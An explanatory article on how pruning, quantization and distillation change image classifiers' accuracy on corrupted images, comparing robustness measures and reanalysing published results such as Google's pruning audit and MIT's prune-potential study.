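# How pruning, quantization and distillation change image classifiers' robustness to corrupted images

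## How classifiers are compressed and how corruption robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as school bus or tabby cat. Almost all of today's classifiers are neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a large table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. During training, an algorithm runs through a collection of labelled photographs many times and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Each full pass through the collection is called an epoch.

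AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has about 61 million weights, and a phone or a battery-powered camera has to fetch them from memory to classify a picture. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) reports that one fetch from main memory uses 640 picojoules, while an addition uses less than one. Engineers therefore compress networks before deploying them, and usually check the result on clean test photographs. That check can miss damage. A Google audit found that pruned classifiers could fail on corrupted images while keeping nearly all their clean accuracy. How general the problem is depends on the compression method and, more than one might expect, on how one measures the loss of robustness.

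### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Sparsity is the fraction removed, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains. The most common method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, because a weight close to zero is assumed to contribute little to the next layer. This rule is crude, since a small weight that multiplies a large activation can matter more than its size suggests. Older methods such as Optimal Brain Damage instead use second derivatives to estimate how much the training error would rise without each weight, but this takes far more computation.

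Han and colleagues trained a network normally, deleted every weight below a threshold, and then retrained the remaining weights from their existing values. Without retraining, AlexNet could lose about half its weights before its accuracy fell. Repeated rounds of pruning and retraining shrank it from 61 million weights to 6.7 million while its error stayed at 42.8% on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. The first layer, which reads the pixels, kept 84% of its weights, while the two largest layers near the output kept 9%.

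Deleting individual weights in this way is called unstructured pruning. *Prune Your Model Before Distill It* (2021) points out that it leaves the architecture unchanged, with as many channels in every layer as before. The deleted weights become zeros in the tables, and ordinary processors gain little speed from scattered zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels. A filter is a small block of weights that a layer slides across the image to detect one pattern, and its output forms one channel. Structured pruning leaves a smaller network of the normal kind, which any chip can run faster. But it is less selective, because removing a filter removes its large weights as well as its small ones.

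Pruning schedules also vary. One-shot pruning cuts the network to the target sparsity in a single step and then retrains it. Iterative pruning alternates smaller cuts with retraining. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) removes 20% of the remaining weights per round, a common choice, so ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original weights. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* (2021) gives an example of how much training this can require. For a network first trained for 200 epochs, reaching 98% sparsity takes 18 rounds, which brings the total to 3,800 epochs if every round repeats the full training length. Gradual pruning avoids much of this extra training by raising the sparsity in small steps during one training run, while the remaining weights continue to train.

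Han and colleagues could cut AlexNet to a fifth of its size in one step without losing accuracy, and to a ninth by pruning iteratively. In *One Shot vs. Iterative*, Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025) held the ranking rule and target sparsity fixed and found that one-shot pruning did better at low pruning ratios and iterative pruning at high ones. The schedule may also confound robustness comparisons, because a network pruned over 18 rounds has fewer weights than the original dense network but has also had thousands of epochs of extra training.

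### Quantization

Networks normally store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Quantization replaces it with an integer of far fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits allow only 16. For a weight w, the stored integer is

q = round(w/s) + z

and the value recovered from it is

w′ = s(q − z).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero-point z is the integer that represents zero, which is useful when the range of numbers is not centred on zero. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu et al., 2023) uses the same scheme with the sign of z reversed. With t bits, the integers run from −2ᵗ⁻¹ to 2ᵗ⁻¹ − 1, and quantization clips anything outside that range to the nearest end.

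Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and z is 0. At 8 bits the largest integer is 127, so s is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.18 becomes round(45.72) = 46 and is converted back to 0.1811, an error of 0.6%. At 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so s is about 0.071. The same weight becomes round(2.52) = 3 and is converted back to 0.214, an error of 19%. At 4 bits, any weight smaller in magnitude than half a step, about 0.036, becomes exactly zero, so coarse quantization also prunes some weights.

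Quantizing the weights alone saves memory. Quantizing the activations too lets the chip multiply integers, which is faster, but activations change with every image. Engineers commonly fix the activations' range in advance using a sample of clean images, and a noisy or foggy image may push activations outside that range. Quantization could plausibly reduce accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones for this reason, though the size of the effect in practice has to be measured.

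Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a trained network to lower numerical precision without retraining its weights. Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains or fine-tunes the network with rounding in place, so that the weights can adjust to reduce the harm rounding does. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would halt training, so QAT usually computes the weight updates as though the rounding step were absent. QAT generally gives higher accuracy than PTQ, but it needs training data and more computation.

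### Distillation

Distillation leaves the large network alone and uses it to train a small one. The large network is the teacher and the small one the student. A classifier's last layer produces a score for each category, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores v₁, v₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T).

The number T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. If a teacher gives a photograph the scores 6 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for truck, the probabilities at T = 1 are 95%, 5% and 0.2%, which is hardly more informative than the label "dog". At T = 3 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can learn from them which categories resemble each other.

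The student minimises a combination of two terms:

L = (1 − α) · H(label, student at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(teacher at T ‖ student at T).

H is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's softened probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they differ more. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms, and the factor T² compensates for softening, which reduces the second term's influence on the student's weights. The loss has no term for corrupted images. It trains the student to match its teacher on the training images, and if those are clean, the student is not guaranteed to match the teacher on foggy ones.

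### The corrupted test sets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test sets that became standard for measuring corruption robustness. One of them, ImageNet-C, algorithmically applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severities each, producing 75 versions of every photograph. The mildest versions are hard to notice, while the most severe nearly obliterate the picture. The corruptions fall into four families. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of the clean photographs, and its error rate on each corruption gives an idea of how hard that corruption is.

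| Family | Corruptions, with AlexNet's error averaged over five severities |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast 85.3%, elastic distortion 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG compression 60.7% |

These distortions do not depend on the classifier being tested, and the benchmark measures average performance over them. An adversarial attack, by contrast, searches for a small change that will fool one particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, and supply four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning.

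CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are made the same way from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 categories. Averages from different papers do not always cover the same corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts 19 types in the CIFAR sets, including the four extra types, and 15 in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with "Gaussian noise" also has some JPEG damage.

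A more basic limitation is that the corruptions are synthetic. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models. They found that unusually high resistance to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with unusually high accuracy on ImageNetV2, a freshly collected set of ordinary photographs. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore evidence of robustness to noise, blur and simulated weather, but little evidence of robustness to other changes in images.

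The corruptions also differ in how they affect fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and grain. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how each corruption changes the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it adds a lot of fine detail compared with a photograph. Many blurs remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies.

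To put a number on this, Yin and colleagues take the difference between the corrupted image C(X) and the clean image X, and compute the share of its energy that survives a filter H which passes only high frequencies:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖².

Adding grain and erasing edges both raise this number, because it measures the size of the change, not its direction. Grouping them makes sense for networks that rely less on fine detail, since they should suffer less from both. Networks trained on noisy images improved on noise and many blurs but got worse on fog and contrast. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. An average over 15 corruptions can therefore stay level while a model improves on some and gets worse on others, and this might also happen when a model is compressed. Frequency does not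 explain everything, though. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise whose spectrum matched that of fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

### From error rates to a single score

Raw error rates are awkward to average when some corruptions are so much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a reference model. If E(s, c) is a model's error on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

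CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_ref(s, c),

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the reference and remark that any baseline would do. So an mCE means little until one knows the reference. A study that divides by its own dense model gives that model an mCE of 100 by construction.

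A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate all round. The relative mCE tries to remove this effect by subtracting each model's clean error first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_ref(s, c) − E_ref,clean],

again averaged over the corruptions. The two scores can give opposite verdicts. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as the workhorse of this literature, has an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, and a relative mCE of 105.0. Gaussian noise shows how. ResNet-50 errs on about 71% of the noisy images and AlexNet on 88.6%, so ResNet-50 is clearly the better classifier of noisy images. But ResNet-50 has climbed 47 points from its clean error of 23.9%, and AlexNet only 45 from its own. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress on corrupted images between the two networks was progress in accuracy generally.

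### What counts as a disproportionate loss

The same difficulty affects any claim that compression does disproportionate harm. In a hypothetical example, a dense model scores 76% on clean images and 40% on corrupted ones, and its compressed version scores 75% and 36%. Compression has lowered clean accuracy by 1 point (1.3% of its starting value) and corrupted accuracy by 4 points (10%).

Even among uncompressed models, lower accuracy on clean images tends to come with a larger drop in accuracy on corrupted ones. In the ResNet results that Taori and colleagues list, going from 152 layers to 18 lowers clean accuracy from 78.3% to 69.8% and corrupted accuracy from 47.8% to 35.0%, a loss of about 1.5 corrupted points for every clean point. It is therefore more useful to call a loss disproportionate only if it exceeds what the drop in clean accuracy would predict.

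Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, expresses this directly:

ρ = corrupted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

The function β gives the corrupted accuracy typical of ordinary uncompressed models at a given clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues obtain it by fitting a straight line after transforming both accuracies with the logit, log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Fitting such a line to their figures for the five ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers gives

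logit β(a) ≈ 1.117 · logit(a) − 1.551.

Their corrupted accuracies are averages over 38 corruption settings instead of the standard 15, so this line is only an illustration. It predicts 43.5% accuracy on corrupted images for a model with 76% clean accuracy and 42.0% for a model with 75%. The lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 1.5 of the 4 points lost on corrupted images, and the other 2.5 are the disproportionate loss.

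In the invented pair, the compressed model does worse on every measure. The measures would disagree for a slightly different compressed model, such as one that scores 70% on clean images and 33% on corrupted ones.

| Measure | Dense model (76, 40) | Compressed (75, 36) | Compressed (70, 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point drop from clean to corrupted | 36 | 39 | 37 |
| Relative drop from clean to corrupted | 47.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
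| Error ratio, corrupted to clean | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.23 |
| Effective robustness | −3.5 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

The 70/33 model is less robust than its dense parent by point drop and by relative drop (the measure that Xiao and colleagues use), but more robust by error ratio and effective robustness. A paper could therefore report either conclusion without miscalculating. The model's accuracy on corrupted images is 7 points below its parent's, so it would make more mistakes in a camera used in bad weather, whatever its effective robustness. Taori and colleagues similarly argue that a useful method for improving robustness should raise both effective robustness and accuracy on the altered images.

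Effective robustness seems the best of these measures for deciding whether a loss is disproportionate, but its reliability depends on how well the line fits. Unpruned ResNet-50 falls about 2 points below the line fitted to its own family, so an excess loss of 2.5 points is not far outside the ordinary scatter. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how closely models follow such lines, using a similar transformation, the probit. On CIFAR-10-C, the line explained 99% of the variance for fog but only 44% for Gaussian noise. The fits were generally better on ImageNet-C.

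Where the line held, changing a network's depth, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line, not off it. For fog on CIFAR-10-C, at least, a compressed model well below the line is therefore less accurate on corrupted images than a smaller uncompressed network with the same clean accuracy would usually be. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, an equal drop below the line would be much weaker evidence that compression was the cause, because uncompressed models with the same clean accuracy already differ widely in their accuracy on noisy images.

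### Two baselines

Researchers also have to choose what to compare the compressed model with. Comparing it with its dense parent shows the owner of a trained network how much accuracy compression will lose. Comparing it with an uncompressed model of the same small size helps someone whose memory budget rules out the dense parent. The two comparisons can easily give different answers. Suppose an ordinary network trained from scratch at the size of the 75/36 model reaches 71% accuracy on clean images and 33% on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, the compressed model is then 4 points worse than its parent but 3 points better than the small network trained from scratch. Han and colleagues noted something similar for clean accuracy, which fell by 4% when AlexNet's layers were simply made smaller but did not fall with pruning.

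Whether two networks are "the same size" also depends on how size is measured. Pruning cut AlexNet's weights by a factor of nine but its computation only by a factor of three, so a small dense network with as many weights as the pruned one will not match it in computation. An 8-bit network takes up about as much memory as a 32-bit network with a quarter of the weights. For distillation, the natural control is the same student architecture trained on the labels alone, which isolates the teacher's contribution.

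An early test by Hendrycks and Dietterich shows that how robust a compressed network appears can depend heavily on which network it is compared with. They tested CondenseNet, a compact design with pruned filters that derives from a larger network called DenseNet, and judged it slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy. It had a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, with AlexNet as the reference. DenseNet-121 was clearly more robust, with a clean error of 25.6% and an mCE of 73.4. But VGG-19 with batch normalization, an older and much bigger network, had a clean error of 25.8% and a slightly worse mCE than CondenseNet, at 81.6. Architecture alone can shift the mCE by eight points at nearly equal clean accuracy, so a comparison across network families provides little evidence about the effect of pruning.

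## Google's audit of pruned ImageNet classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019, revised 2021), Hooker, Courville and colleagues studied what a network loses when pruning barely changes its average accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% sparsity, with dense networks for comparison. At each level they independently trained a population of networks. Two dense networks that start from different random weights already disagree on some images, so comparing a single dense network with a single pruned one could not have shown which disagreements came from pruning.

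The team used gradual magnitude pruning. In the common form of this method, which Zhu and Gupta proposed in 2017, sparsity rises from zero to a target S between training steps t₀ and t₁ according to

s(t) = S · [1 − (1 − (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀))³].

Halfway through the pruning period, a network being pruned to 90% sparsity has lost 79% of its weights. The cuts are large early on and small later, which gives the remaining weights time to adjust. The extra epochs of iterative pruning are not a confounder here. However, the audit compares populations of sparse and dense networks, and no sparse network in it is a pruned copy of a particular dense one.

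Pruning 90% of the weights lowered average clean accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%. The audit examined how that loss was spread across categories and individual photographs, then tested the pruned networks on corrupted images.

### Categories and photographs that change

For the categories, Hooker's team first subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each category. This removes the general decline, so a category counts as changed only if it did better or worse than the average category. They then compared the dense and pruned populations with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means that does not assume equal variances:

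t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two populations' mean adjusted accuracies on the category, s₁² and s₂² are the variances among networks, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of networks. At 90% sparsity, mean adjusted accuracy shifted by a statistically significant amount in 637 of the 1,000 categories. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 50 such shifts.

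This is strong evidence that pruning redistributes errors, but the 637 categories did not necessarily become much worse. Some of them must have improved relative to the average, because the adjusted accuracies add up to zero over all categories. The test also detects small shifts. If each population has 30 networks, and their accuracy on a category has a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of little more than 1 point is significant. Since ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per category, 1 point is equivalent to half a photograph.

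To study individual photographs, the audit introduced pruning identified exemplars, images on which the dense and pruned populations have different modal predictions. A population's modal prediction is the category its networks predict most often for an image. The definition doesn't use the true label, so an exemplar may be an image that only the pruned networks get right.

Hooker's team found that the exemplars were much harder than other images for both dense and pruned networks. This is partly due to the definition, because the two populations' modal predictions differ on every exemplar. At most one can be right, so their average accuracy on the exemplars cannot exceed 50%. The modal prediction also changes easily when a population is almost evenly divided on an image, and for some images it would differ even between two populations of dense networks.

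*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), a later study of faces, shows that compression can change how a network classifies some images while accuracy stays level. The researchers trained 30 ResNet-18 networks at each sparsity to decide whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, had blond hair. They renamed the exemplars "compression identified" because the study also covered quantization.

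| Compression | Clean accuracy | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | – |
| 30% sparsity | 94.75% | 555 |
| 50% sparsity | 94.81% | 638 |
| 70% sparsity | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% sparsity | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% sparsity | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% sparsity | 90.98% | 8,754 |
| 8-bit PTQ, two methods | 94.65% | 404 and 414 |

At 50% sparsity, accuracy was slightly higher than without pruning, but the majority answer changed on 638 images. Accuracy on the exemplars was close to 50% at most sparsity levels, no better than guessing between two answers.

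The face study also proposed a finer measure, the taxicab distance, which adds up the changes in the number of votes for each answer. Suppose the dense networks vote 18 to 12 for "blond" and the pruned ones vote 12 to 18. The majority changes, and the distance is 12. If the vote on another image goes from 30 to 0 to 16 to 14, the distance is 28, but the majority stays the same, so the image is not an exemplar. The original definition can therefore exclude images whose votes shift a lot and include images whose votes shift less. Ranking images by distance lets a person inspect the most affected ones first, without needing labels for age or sex. *Compress and Compare* (2024) describes an interactive tool for checking compressed models and applies a similar idea, sorting face images by the change in error rate between an uncompressed network and one at 99% compression.

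### What the corruption table supports

Hooker's team tested the pruned networks' robustness on ImageNet-C and reported accuracy for 12 of its 15 corruptions. These include all three kinds of noise but not motion blur, snow or frost. The table below compares the mildest and most severe of three cases, with the losses calculated in three ways.

| Test images | Dense | 90% sparsity | Point drop | Relative drop | Relative rise in error |
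|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 72.60% | 4.08 | 5.3% | 17.5% |
| Brightness | 69.49% | 64.12% | 5.37 | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | 16.94 | 40.1% | 29.3% |

Impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture, stands out by every measure. A pruned network that scores 4 points lower than the unpruned one on clean photographs scores 17 points lower on photographs with this noise.

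The result for brightness is less clear. The relative drop in accuracy is almost 50% larger than on clean images, but errors rise by the same proportion in both cases. A given loss in points also produces a larger relative drop when the starting accuracy is low. If pruning had lowered accuracy on impulse noise by 4.08 points, the same as on clean images, the relative drop would have been 9.7%, compared with 5.3% on clean images. The audit reports its corruption results mainly as relative drops, which makes the harm look larger on the harder corruptions even where the loss in points is similar.

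The audit's main text and table also disagree on its most quoted figure. The main text reports a relative drop of 40.11% for shot noise, which it calls the worst case, but the table lists 29.71% for shot noise and 40.12% for impulse noise. Dividing the tabulated accuracies for impulse noise gives 40.11%, so the main text's figure is most likely correct but belongs to impulse noise.

Accuracy fell by an average of about 7.3 points across the 12 corruptions, against 4.1 on clean images. The average drop was about 14.2 points for the three types of noise and about 5.1 for the other nine corruptions (defocus, frosted-glass and zoom blur, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). The three types of noise account for nearly half of the total loss, and roughly three quarters of the loss beyond that on clean images.

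This average omits motion blur, snow and frost. If losses on these three were similar to those on the nine milder corruptions, the average loss over the full ImageNet-C set would be about 6.9 points.

Whether 5.1 points is disproportionate depends on how much an ordinary, less accurate network would lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich published results for dense ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 that can be compared on the same 12 corruptions. Multiplying each network's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives the raw errors, which differ between the two networks as follows.

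| Average point drop | ResNet-50 pruned to 90% sparsity | Dense ResNet-18 in place of dense ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Three noises | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Nine other corruptions | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| All twelve | 7.3 | 5.7 |

Switching to the shallower dense network lowers accuracy equally on noisy and clean images, while pruning lowers it three and a half times as much on noisy images as on clean ones. So lower overall accuracy alone does not explain the pruned ResNet's weakness on noise.

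Whether the pruned network lost more accuracy than expected on the other nine corruptions depends on the comparison. ResNet-18 lost about 0.9 points on them for every point of clean accuracy it lost. At that rate, the pruned network would have lost 3.5 points, but it lost 5.1. The line fitted to the five ResNets that Taori and colleagues tested is steeper, and predicts a loss of 5.9 points in average corrupted accuracy when clean accuracy falls from 76.68% to 72.60%. That average includes noise corruptions, so the prediction does not apply exactly to these nine, but it does show that a loss of 5.1 points could be quite ordinary. Over all 12 corruptions, the pruned network lost about 1.5 points more than the fitted line predicts and 3.6 points more than the comparison with ResNet-18 predicts.

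Hendrycks and Dietterich's dense ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.1%, nearly the same as the audit's dense networks, but classified only about 23% of the impulse-noise images correctly. The audit's dense networks scored 42% on those images, and its pruned networks scored 25%. On brightness, the two sets of dense networks differed by less than 2 points. Something other than pruning therefore changed accuracy on impulse noise by about 19 points, compared with about 17 points for pruning.

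The training recipe or the way each team prepared the images might be responsible. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has its own code for generating ImageNet-C. According to the release notes, a later version added missing corruptions and fixed the order of cropping and resizing. If the audit used the first version, that could explain both the shortened list of corruptions and the high scores on noise, since shrinking an image after adding noise averages neighbouring pixels and removes some of the grain. The dense and pruned networks would still have been tested on the same images, so the finding that pruning hurt performance on noise would stand, but the 17-point loss might differ on the standard files.

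The audit also covered quantized networks. In its category-level tests, 8-bit integer quantization had milder effects than heavy pruning, and the CelebA counts above show the same pattern. But Hooker's team ran only the pruned networks on ImageNet-C, so their quantization results apply to clean photographs and don't show how 8-bit networks handle noise or fog.

### Rare examples and spare capacity

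Hooker's team explained their results through capacity, roughly how much a network can store in its weights. Most photographs in a category resemble many others, and a small number of weights can capture what they share. On this account, many of the remaining weights are used for rare and atypical images, the "long tail" of the data. Removing those weights has little effect on average accuracy because few test images depend on them.

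*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) gives a reason to take this seriously. It uses a definition of memorization that one can measure for each training image i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, when i is in the training set) − P(correct on i, when i is left out).

The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. An ordinary school bus might score 0.01, because the network would recognize it from the other buses. A bus painted as a whale might be recognized in 90% of runs that include it and 10% of runs that do not, for a score of 0.8. The theory holds that memorizing such images improves test accuracy on long-tailed data, because similar images appear in the test set often enough. It predicts that compression, by limiting memorization, will disproportionately harm under-represented groups. The paper cites differential privacy as a precedent, a training method that formally limits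 how much a network can memorize and was already known to have this effect.

Dam, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*, tested more directly whether the images on which full and compressed networks disagree are related to memorized training data. They found evidence of this relationship across several architectures and compression methods, which supports the account for ordinary photographs. But the relationship is a correlation, and any two networks are likely to disagree on images that need memorizing.

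The CelebA study's results on rare groups are more mixed than its conclusion suggests. At 95% sparsity, the false positive rate, the share of non-blond people whom the network called blond, rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women. Hooker and colleagues linked this to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. They concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes" to preserve overall accuracy.

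A false positive for men is a non-blond man whom the network labelled blond, and non-blond men are common in the collection. The false positive rate for men also rose only from 0.93% to about 1.39%. Mistakes about blond men appear in the false negative rate, the share of blond people whom the network failed to recognise as blond. That rate rose from 62.65% to about 67.9% for men (5.3 points) and from 19.09% to about 26.8% for women (7.7 points). Pruning therefore increased errors more for blond women, the common group, than for blond men, the rare one, in both percentage points and relative terms, although the networks were far worse on blond men both before and after pruning.

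The results by age fit better with the claim that pruning disproportionately harms under-represented groups. Older people are under-represented in CelebA, and their overall error rate rose from 5.73% to about 7.8%, while young people's rose from 5.17% to about 6.2%. The other comparison supports the claim only for false positives.

The account needs further argument to cover ImageNet-C, because that test set consists of the ordinary validation photographs with a distortion added. A photograph of a typical dog still shows a typical dog after heavy noise is added, and the network probably did not need to memorize an unusual training image to recognise the clean version. Even if the noise itself makes the image atypical, rarity alone does not explain why the audit's losses were much smaller on average for corruptions outside the noise family, since fog, contrast changes and zoom blur also make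 images unlike the training photographs.

Loss of fine detail alone does not explain the pattern either. Yin and colleagues showed that noise and many blurs both change an image's high frequencies. If pruning had reduced accuracy as much on the audit's three blurs as on its three noises, the blurs would account for nearly all the points lost across the nine non-noise corruptions, and the remainder would be smaller than the loss on brightness alone. Pruning must therefore have reduced accuracy less on the blurs than on noise, on average, unless it improved accuracy on some of the other corruptions.

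Hooker's team also asked people to describe a sample of ImageNet photographs, some of them exemplars. Exemplars more often showed several objects, had a wrong or inadequate label, or required a fine distinction between similar categories. All three can make a photograph ambiguous, which fits the idea that pruning changes the network's answer on difficult cases.

Image corruption did not follow the pattern. Participants marked 13.72% of the exemplars as corrupted, against 14.37% of the comparison images, although the team wrote in its summary that exemplars "over-index on atypical or noisy images". If the same weakness made pruned networks fail both on exemplars and on ImageNet-C, one would expect corrupted images to be at least slightly more common among the exemplars.

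The human study cannot rule out a shared cause. Damage in ImageNet's own photographs may rarely be as severe as the benchmark's, or may be of other kinds, and people may not notice grain that affects a network. Still, the audit's two findings need separate explanations. Pruning changes the answers on ambiguous clean photographs, and it sharply lowers accuracy on noisy ones. The capacity account is reasonably well supported for the first finding but has little direct support for the second. Later work on lottery-ticket pruning attributes the loss of accuracy to how the weights were removed, not to how few remain.

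## How far a trained network can be pruned before corrupted accuracy falls

The Google audit measured corrupted accuracy at a few fixed levels of sparsity. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues at MIT, 2021) instead measured the highest sparsity at which a network still performs about as well as it did before pruning, separately for clean images and for each type of corruption. This sparsity was often above 80% for clean images but close to zero for some kinds of noise.

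### The pruning loop

Liebenwein's team trained each network to completion, then pruned it in rounds. In each round they cut a fixed share of the remaining weights or filters and retrained the rest from their existing values. They repeated the whole original training schedule each time, including its high early learning rates, a procedure known as learning-rate rewinding. For ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, that meant 182 epochs per round. The published settings appear to remove 15% of the remaining weights per round, in which case reaching 85% sparsity takes about 12 rounds and nearly 2,200 epochs of retraining.

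The team compared four rules for choosing what to remove.

| Rule | Removes | Measure of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight thresholding | Weights | The weight's absolute value |
| SiPP | Weights | The weight's absolute value times the activation it multiplies |
| Filter thresholding | Filters | The sum of the filter's absolute weights |
| PFP | Filters | The largest SiPP-style score among the next-layer weights that read the filter's output |

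Weight thresholding is ordinary magnitude pruning. SiPP needs a small batch of images to measure activations. Both rank all the weights in the network together. Filter thresholding removes the same share of filters from every layer, while PFP sets each layer's share using theoretical error bounds.

Six of the networks classified CIFAR-10 images: ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers, VGG16, DenseNet22 and WRN16-8, a "wide" residual network with few layers and many channels. Two more, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, classified ImageNet photographs. A ninth network, DeeplabV3, labelled each pixel of the photographs in Pascal VOC, an object-recognition dataset. All tests on the standard corruptions used severity 3 of 5.

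### Prune potential

Liebenwein and colleagues call the highest acceptable sparsity the prune potential. For a dense network with weights θ and a set of test images D, it is

P(θ, D) = max (1 − ‖c‖₀ / ‖θ‖₀), subject to error of pruned network on D − error of dense network on D ≤ δ.

Here c is a mask with a 1 for every weight that remains and a 0 for every weight removed, and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. The only candidates are the masks that the pruning loop produces. The margin δ is half a percentage point. A prune potential of 85% on foggy images therefore means that the loop removed 85% of the parent network's weights and lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy on those images.

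The results for one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network are typical. The "lowest" column gives the prune potential on the corruption that allowed the least pruning.

| Network and rule | Clean | Average over corruptions | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, weight thresholding | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, SiPP | 86.4% | 70.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, filter thresholding | 65.0% | 55.3% | 0% |
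| ResNet-20, PFP | 66.5% | 53.9% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, weight thresholding | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, SiPP | 81.6% | 57.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, filter thresholding | 13.7% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, PFP | 30.4% | 22.5% | 0% |

Filter thresholding on ResNet-18 shows almost no gap between clean and corrupted images only because it could remove very little of the network.

ResNet-20 had almost no prune potential on Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. Speckle noise also lowered accuracy at every sparsity tested, whereas the curve for JPEG compression closely followed the clean-image curve. The four types of noise may account for nearly all of the drop in average prune potential. If weight thresholding had a prune potential of zero on these four and its clean value of 84.9% on the other 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the average would be 67.0%, close to the reported 66.7%. The match is probably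 partly luck, since the other corruptions will not all have equalled the clean value. But it is consistent with the Google audit, where noise also caused most of the damage.

A prune potential of zero can mean that the network lost 0.6 points of accuracy at every sparsity or that it lost 10. Half a point is also a narrow margin, and accuracy varies more at random between runs on noisy images. This variation alone is unlikely to explain the zeros, because prune potential is the largest sparsity that passes. With many sparsities tried, one network passing by chance would raise the score. Liebenwein's team also tried margins from 0 to 5 points and still found large differences between corruptions.

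The team measured the loss as the difference in excess error, which is the drop in corrupted accuracy minus the drop in clean accuracy. Averaged over the corruptions, it reached about 2 points for weight pruning and 3 for filter pruning on ResNet-20, and it tended to grow with sparsity. The audit's 90% sparse ResNet-50 gives a similar figure of 3.2 points, although the test sets differ.

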